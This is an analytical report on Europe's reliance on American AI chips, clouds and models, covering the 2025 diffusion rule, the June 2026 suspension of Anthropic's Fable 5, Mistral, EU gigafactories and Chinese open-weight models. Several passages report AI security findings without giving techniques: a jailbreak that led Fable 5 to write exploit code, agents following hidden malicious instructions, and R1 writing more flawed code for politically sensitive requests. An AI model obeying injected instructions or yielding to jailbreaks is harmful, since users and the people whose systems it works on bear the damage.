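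Ten EU members were in the top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were in the middle tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

Each middle-tier country could import computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double this. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the limit, and companies that met American security standards could apply for larger allocations. The ordinary limit was tight for anyone with ambitions in AI. The Commission's planned "gigafactories" are to hold about 100,000 advanced chips each, twice a country's ordinary limit.

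American hyperscalers could get approval to build in middle-tier countries such as Poland without counting toward the national chip limits, if they put no more than 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one of these countries. A Polish bank would often have found it easier to rent computing power from Microsoft than to buy it from a Polish company that had to compete for scarce chips. The rule would therefore probably have increased Poland's dependence on American clouds.

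European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected on the day the White House announced the rule, arguing that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland was especially annoyed, since it hosts about 10,000 American troops and spends a larger share of its GDP on defence than any other NATO member. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticised the decision and said Poland would try to get it changed. American suppliers sided with Poland, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly urged the new administration to drop the limits on allies, naming Poland among them.

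The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". No European country reached a limit. But the episode is awkward for Atlanticists, because a president who valued alliances had ranked some of America's most loyal European partners below France. It also complicates the view that Trump is to blame for Europe's problem, since his administration removed the rule.

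### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find and fix flaws in software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

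The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and no reason to recall a commercial model. Anthropic later tested several older models, its own and competitors', and reported that they could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Commerce Department researchers who tested the safeguards also considered them very strong.

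Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, so the model's developer may know little about the user.

European customers lost Fable 5 three days after its public release, so few can have depended on it. They could also return to its predecessor, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other older models stayed available. The direct damage was probably small, and the case matters mainly because the government showed how quickly it could act and how little warning it would give.

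David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. European users therefore regained access on terms that Anthropic had settled with the American government. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists the conditions: Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

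The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, but ENISA began testing the model only in September, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it did not get the newer version, 5.1. OpenAI was faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release in September. In June, Washington had restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. OpenAI limited the model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

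### The G7 and VivaTech

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the order. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to the Associated Press in Newsday (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use the most advanced models. Ursula von der Leyen was milder. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models.

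At VivaTech the same week, ministers talked more about independence. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said the suspension had shown that "rules can change overnight", and that sovereignty meant still being able to act when they did, Euronews reported. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, described the shutdown as a significant step towards making such cutoffs normal.

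So Europeans asked for access and for independence in the same week. These requests are compatible because building a European alternative takes years and companies need good models in the meantime. But by October the request for access had achieved little. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, written for CEPA, recounts that France dropped its objections to the EU joining Pax Silica after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to chips and models, but he didn't get one. By contrast, American officials have promised to keep supplying the United Arab Emirates with chips as long as it meets their security terms, and they called that promise "ironclad".

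Reiners nonetheless thinks Europe's fears are overblown. He argues that officials reacted hastily to a reported security flaw with the only tool they had, and that a White House trying to coerce allies would choose a measure less harmful to American companies. He is probably right about the motive. But a European bank that loses access to a model on a Friday evening has the same problem whatever the motive, and an accidental cutoff may be more likely than a hostile one.

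The next order could also be easier to limit to foreign users. The June shutdown hit American customers as hard as foreign ones, which gave Washington a strong reason to end it quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to review whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such checks, the government could cut off Europeans alone, with less harm at home.

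### The case for continuing to buy American

The best argument for continued reliance is that American companies want European customers and Washington wants them to have those customers. Rudolph put trade and investment between the EU and the United States at €1.6 trillion in 2023 and considered a deliberate cutoff a remote possibility, because even hinting at one could do lasting damage to American technology companies in Europe. In November 2026 Malte Lohan, head of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, urged Europeans to move from strategic autonomy to "strategic complementarity", according to the chamber's *Examining where transatlantic trade goes from here with POLITICO*.

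Both governments put this interest into the joint trade statement of August 2025. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, so that the chips would not leak to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once the requirements were in place. This guarantee is weak because the statement is not legally binding, companies rather than the Commission buy most of the chips, and the United States promised only to try. The promise did not help European users in June 2026, because that part of the text covers chips and not models.

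Quality is a stronger reason to buy American. A European company that refuses the best models while its competitors use them may lose business every day, whereas a cutoff might never come. European cloud alternatives could also cost up to 40% more, Karine Brunet of the consultancy Capgemini said in a Reuters report on Euronext. A study for CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, put the cost of curbing the use of American clouds at €115 billion, according to *US tech giants warn Europe that ditching US tech giants could cost* (Page, 2026). That figure is probably at the high end, given who paid for the study. It also covers a broad shift away from American providers, while most governments are considering a narrower one for sensitive services.

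Price is a weaker reason to buy American models than to buy American cloud services. Reiners considers Chinese open-weight models comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run, so a European buyer who cared only about cost might not choose an American model.

### "Sovereign" clouds from American companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have tried to address the legal worries with products and commitments. Amazon has EU residents operate its European Sovereign Cloud, which it governs separately from its other cloud regions. Microsoft lets customers hold their own encryption keys, promises to contest in court any order to suspend its European operations, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Google offers a version of its cloud that can run without a connection to outside networks.

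These measures help because an American court order yields only scrambled files if the customer alone holds the key. But a service usually has to decrypt data to work on it, and an AI model has to process a prompt in unencrypted form before it can answer. Chips that keep data encrypted in memory during processing are reducing this exposure, though Chavez does not consider them a complete solution yet, especially for training large models. No contract can override a sanctions order, so Microsoft's promises might delay a cutoff but could not prevent one. Clara Chappaz, as France's digital minister, warned of "sovereignty washing", in which American providers sell dependence under a European label.

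A joint venture offers more protection. S3NS uses Google's cloud software, but the French defence company Thales controls the business and runs it from France. It holds SecNumCloud, a demanding French security certificate that limits foreign ownership. This arrangement is close to what Draghi recommended. The Commission accepted S3NS as part of a programme of sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026). American authorities would find it much harder to demand data from S3NS than from Google. They could still forbid Google to send updates, which would make the cloud less secure over time.

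European-owned cloud providers also depend on American chips. This includes the four groups that won the Commission's contracts in April 2026, whose leaders include StackIT of Germany and Scaleway of France. The contracts are worth only about €30 million a year, in a European cloud market that Synergy put at around €60 billion in 2024. They matter more as a model for other buyers. The Dutch government signed a framework agreement with StackIT, also in April 2026, and the Danish state railway and Swiss federal agencies have included sovereignty requirements in recent tenders.

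### Selective refusal

The Dutch decision on Solvinity shows that a government can limit its reliance on American technology without trying to replace all of it. Solvinity hosts DigiD, the login that people in the Netherlands use to file taxes and access public services. In November 2025, the American company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity. Members of the Dutch parliament objected that this would bring DigiD within reach of American law, and the government blocked the sale in May 2026.

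Blocking the sale caused the Dutch state little disruption, because Solvinity was already doing the work. But the government did not apply the same principle to everything it buys. In late 2025 the Dutch tax authority had announced a move to Microsoft 365, saying that no European product met its needs, and a month after the Solvinity decision the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. Critics could call this inconsistent, since tax data is about as sensitive as a login. A more generous reading is that the government accepted new dependencies only where it had no working alternative. That policy limits new dependence but does little about the systems that already run on American clouds.

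### What Trump's second term changed

Europeans worried about American technology long before 2025. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed how American intelligence used data from technology companies, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive agreements on data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. France had already put public money into two "sovereign cloud" companies in 2012, and neither survived as an independent competitor. Germany and France launched Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure project, in 2019. Macron's 2023 interview and the AI Diffusion Rule date from Biden's presidency.

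The early debate was mostly about privacy, but in Trump's second term it shifted to whether Washington might cut off Europe's access to American technology. In March 2025 his administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and Europeans began to ask what else it might withhold. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes rumours of a kill switch in the F-35 fighter jet and suggests that Europe might start "de-risking" from the United States as well as from China. Washington also sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court, threatened to annex Greenland and, in December 2025, imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, over Europe's rules for online platforms. These events made it easier to believe that Washington would use its powers against Europeans for political reasons.

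The main US sanctions law dates from 1977, and Congress passed both the CLOUD Act and the current export control law in 2018. A friendlier president could use these powers more sparingly but would still have them, and a promise not to use them would bind the next president only if Congress wrote it into law. Chavez recommends a law that would require notice and a chance to fix the problem before any cutoff of an ally, and would protect hospitals and other essential services. Without such a law, European buyers have to plan for US policy to change during a contract. For example, the Commission's sovereign cloud contracts run until 2032, and Americans elect a new president in 2028.

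## Can Europe replace American AI with its own models or with Chinese ones?

A European company worried about losing access to an American model can buy from the French developer Mistral or download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Neither option matches the best American models, and both create some dependence of their own.

### Mistral and its partners

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023, and within months the company was influencing EU law. In the final negotiations over the AI Act that autumn, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the makers of general-purpose models, arguing that such rules would hold back European developers. Mistral had lobbied for this position, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and owned shares in it. The final law included binding rules anyway, though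 lighter ones for most open models.

In February 2024, a few weeks after EU governments approved the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would offer Mistral's newest model through its Azure cloud and invest €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were furious, because they had heard for months that strict rules would hurt a European champion, which now had an American partner. The Commission said it would look into the deal, and Britain's competition authority concluded in May that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The investment was less than 1% of Mistral's value at the time, so it gave Microsoft little control. Mistral mainly needed access to Microsoft's customers, and that dependence is harder for a European developer to escape.

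In September 2025, the Dutch company ASML invested much more, putting €1.3 billion into Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in return for 11% of the company, according to Associated Press' *ASML invests $1.5B in French AI startup Mistral, forming European tech alliance* (2025). Nvidia also took part. In Reuters' *Analysis-ASML-Mistral AI deal boosts Europe tech hopes as Trump rivalry heats up* (2025), the French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin welcomed "a European investor supporting a European AI champion". Reuters added that big European companies had been slow to invest in local start-ups or buy from them.

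The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. A month later, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $500 billion, more than 35 times as much. Mistral also has less to spend on training, and its models have lagged behind. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, ranked sixth at launch among open-weight models on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers from unnamed models. In July 2026, ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) still described Mistral as behind both OpenAI and DeepSeek, its best-known Chinese rival. The same article noted that Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, near Paris, so it can offer customers computing power as well as models.

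Many business tasks, such as summarising documents or sorting customer emails, do not need the strongest model. Mistral can compete for this work, especially where a customer wants to run the model on its own premises. Mistral is a poor substitute for tasks where a small difference in ability matters a great deal, such as finding software flaws or completing long programming tasks without supervision.

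### One champion for the whole of Europe?

The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe's best AI hope* (2025) described Mistral as the only company on the continent building large models of this kind. Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, an earlier competitor, was Germany's main hope until 2024, when it shifted from building large models to helping customers use AI from various suppliers. The American chipmaker AMD bought another competitor, the Finnish developer Silo AI, the same year.

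The main reason to back a single company is that training a strong model costs roughly the same whether ten million people use it or a hundred million, so splitting the money among several national developers would probably give Europe several weak models. Germany seems to accept this argument, at least in part. In November 2025 the French and German governments agreed to work with Mistral and SAP on AI for public administration.

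Governments outside France have reasons to hesitate before relying on Mistral. If it were the only European supplier, it could raise its prices or fall further behind without losing many public customers. It also has American shareholders, and a future French government might let a foreign company buy it. A Polish ministry that chose Mistral would still depend on a foreign supplier. This would be much safer than depending on an American one, because EU law generally forbids France to restrict exports to other member states, and the ministry could go to court if France tried.

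Some countries have built smaller models of their own. Poland's digital ministry released PLLuM, a family of models for Polish, in February 2025. Swiss universities followed in September with Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than a thousand languages. Such models can help with local languages and give researchers experience, but they cannot replace a frontier model. A country could reasonably fund one and still buy from Mistral.

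### The June 2026 technology package

Mistral needs customers as well as investors, and the Commission wants public buyers to provide some of the demand. The Commission presented a technology package in early June 2026, days before Washington restricted Anthropic's models. Euronews' *L'UE lance une offensive technologique pour réduire sa dépendance* (2026) describes the package as an uncertain bet on cloud and chips. It includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission said in April 2025 should triple the EU's data centre capacity and secure EU-based cloud capacity for highly critical uses.

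According to ABC News, a June report from the Commission to Parliament described service interruptions and foreign access to data as a particular risk for critical uses. It also found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

Governments have argued about public purchasing of cloud services before. From 2020 the EU worked on a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, and France wanted its highest level to exclude providers subject to foreign law. Several governments objected, including those of the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden, as did lobby groups for American technology companies. They feared higher prices and fewer services to choose from, and suspected that the rule would mostly benefit French companies. A draft from March 2024 dropped the requirement.

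The Dutch position has since moved towards the French one. In a joint statement in September, the French and Dutch governments asked for a package that would "create predictable European demand" and give more weight to risk in choosing suppliers (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They also called for European action on both the development of frontier models and access to them. The wording leaves room for disagreement, since a French official could read it as a preference for European suppliers and a Dutch official as a requirement for a few sensitive services.

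The Cloud and AI Development Act needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The first European Chips Act, which governments treated as urgent, took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At a similar pace, the new law would take effect around the beginning of 2028, so it would do little for a European buyer who has to renew a cloud contract in 2027.

### What seven gigafactories could buy

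The gigafactories are the most expensive part of the public programme. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of these computing centres, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre running in the EU. Together they would more than double the computing power of the 19 smaller AI factories that the EU already supports.

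The Commission puts the total cost of the gigafactories at about €30 billion, and expects €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. But only about €1 billion was definite when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). Private money is also the main uncertainty in InvestAI, the €200 billion plan that Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025. When the computing magazine Communications of the ACM asked who would contribute, the Commission declined an interview. So did the business group that had pledged €150 billion of the total, which is led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst.

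Split equally among the seven gigafactories, €30 billion is about €4.3 billion each, or $4.9 billion at the exchange rate of July 2026. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it planned to invest about $200 billion that year, mostly in its cloud business but also in warehouses and satellites. At that rate, Amazon takes nine days to invest the cost of one gigafactory and about nine weeks to invest the cost of all seven. The European money will be spread over several years.

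Even €4.3 billion may not be enough for the planned number of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in August 2025 that an AI data centre drawing a gigawatt of power costs $50–60 billion. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would draw roughly a fifth as much power, 200 megawatts. At that rate it would cost $10–12 billion, about twice the average budget for a gigafactory. The comparison is rough because prices vary with the chips and the site, but it suggests that bidders will have to find more private money or buy cheaper chips.

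Expensive electricity is a smaller problem than the price of chips. A 200-megawatt site running all year uses about 1.75 terawatt-hours. If European power cost €60 more per megawatt-hour than American power, the site's electricity would cost about €105 million more a year. Its €4.3 billion of equipment and buildings would lose around €860 million in value a year if they lasted five years. A quick grid connection may matter more than cheap power, because chips lose value while they sit unused.

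A gigafactory could still be very useful. Hospitals and ministries could run open-weight models on it without sending data to an American provider, and companies could train specialised models for factories or drug research. It could probably also train a large general model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that frontier training will cost billions of dollars from 2027, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. But a leading lab uses most of its computing for experiments before the final training run, and it also has to pay researchers whom American companies are trying to hire. xAI already had 100,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in Memphis in 2024, although they were slower than a gigafactory's would be.

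Spending on the gigafactories would not end Europe's dependence on American chips, because no European company makes a comparable product. The gigafactories would protect Europe quite well against the loss of a cloud service or model, but poorly against a long dispute with Washington over hardware.

### The Paris summit and EFAI

Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted political and business leaders in Paris on 2 December 2026. Eight companies promised to work together on AI: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. All of them except BMW had published a joint appeal in May, which ran in newspapers in eight countries, according to ASML (2026). The text, published by Ericsson as *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, described Europe's loss of competitiveness as a crisis "largely of our own making" and asked governments to let the companies use the full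 scale of the European market.

The Élysée's new appeal, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), sets out conditions for success and industrial projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes several of the projects. Mistral and ASML plan to develop computing capacity for advanced models. Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens want to create large chip design centres for cars, aircraft and robots. BMW, Mistral and Siemens will build models for vehicle design and safety simulations. The projects are fairly close to Draghi's advice to concentrate on industries where Europe is strong, although the computing project goes further.

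The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. That would be nearly 1% of the EU economy, which is a lot for a few projects that have barely begun, and the estimate came from the summit's host. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a total of just over €3 billion. The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could invest in European companies working on AI, chips and satellite communications.

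Seven governments launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory, at the summit. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Poland's membership is notable because its public is among the most Atlanticist in Europe. The laboratory is a non-profit, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years in addition to public computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

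EFAI will look for new AI architectures, including "world models", which learn how physical objects and surroundings behave. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French trade report, puts its computing budget at 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop, or roughly a ninth of one gigafactory. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1, its largest open-weight model of 2024. EFAI could therefore train about three models of that size a year if it did nothing else, which is ample for research but small for competing directly with American labs.

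A laboratory with this budget has good reason to look for a different approach, because it would probably lose a contest over scale. But anyone can use open research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its most successful products on it. A similar discovery by EFAI would benefit Europe more than others only if a European company could quickly turn it into a product.

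### Running a Chinese model in Europe

European users can already try Chinese models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests, and let anyone download and modify it. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research or the purchase of chips. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies have since released strong open-weight models too.

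A company can use ordinary software to load an open-weight model's files onto AI chips. DeepSeek's R1 needs about 700 gigabytes of memory, which one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can provide. Once the company has the files, it can keep its prompts and answers inside its own network, and the developer cannot switch the model off. The company can also disconnect the server from the internet. DeepSeek's app offers none of this protection, because it sends conversations to servers in China.

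Open weights protect European users from being cut off, whoever made the model. Mistral releases many of its models this way, and in August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, which the US government could not switch off on a European server. But a licence can still restrict who may use a model. Meta's terms for Llama 4, in April 2025, withheld the right to use its models from companies based in the EU.

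### Risks that remain on a private server

A downloaded model keeps the censorship its developer trained into it. DeepSeek's R1 often repeats the Chinese government's position on Taiwan or refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when it runs on a private server. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The censorship matters a great deal for schools and newsrooms but very little for a factory that uses a model to read maintenance records. Users can retrain a model to remove some of it.

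Security is a more general concern. The American center also found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were given. Running the model on a private server offers limited protection, because an agent that can send email could still leak a company's data. The center belongs to a government competing with China, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. Its findings are still a good reason to test newer Chinese models before connecting them to anything important.

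In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and in 27% when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of political training, not deliberate sabotage. Inspecting the model's parameters would not have revealed the problem, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from them. Buyers have to find such problems by testing, and they can test only the situations they think of.

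Future supply is also uncertain. Alibaba withheld the weights of its strongest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, and other developers could do the same once they have enough paying customers. Beijing could restrict releases too. Existing copies would still work but would gradually fall behind newer models.

### Restrictions and use

European authorities have mostly acted against DeepSeek's app and online service. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. In June the Berlin data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred users' data to China. Czechia banned DeepSeek's products from its public administration in July, but its cybersecurity agency exempted open-source models that run locally and cannot contact DeepSeek's servers. The Czech approach is sensible because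 it targets the flow of data while still letting people use the model.

It is hard to know how many European companies use Chinese models, because nobody has to register a download. A study by researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. These figures are worldwide, and a downloaded model may never be used. One European user is Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that produced a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and said it had removed the censorship. BMW chose models from Alibaba and DeepSeek for its cars in China, but that is weak evidence of what it would use in Europe.

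### Autonomy or a new dependence

Supporters of Chinese open-weight models can argue that they offer more autonomy than a subscription to an American model. A European company can study the models, change them and keep the result, and it can learn from the research behind them. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka noted that Mistral Large 3 uses essentially the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3, so even Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, has benefited from Chinese openness. A credible alternative may also help European customers negotiate with American suppliers.

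The opposing argument is that free Chinese models could weaken the European companies meant to replace American ones. Mistral, for example, loses a potential customer when a bank runs a free model from Alibaba instead. Cheap Chinese solar panels had a similar effect, helping Europe expand solar power but driving most European manufacturers out of the market. If China stopped exports, the panels already installed in Europe would keep working, as would downloaded models, but the dependence would appear when Europe needed new ones.

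The more easily users can change models, the less serious this dependence will be. A company can often switch easily if it uses standard software and has its own tests for comparing results. Switching becomes harder once the company has retrained a model on its own data or built agents around that model's particular behaviour. A European company could use an American model for its hardest work and keep a tested open-weight model ready on its own server. During a shutdown like that of June 2026, the company could continue working, though the replacement would do some tasks less well. For sensitive uses, a somewhat weaker model from Mistral may be the better fallback, because Mistral is based in Paris and the company can enforce its contract under EU law.
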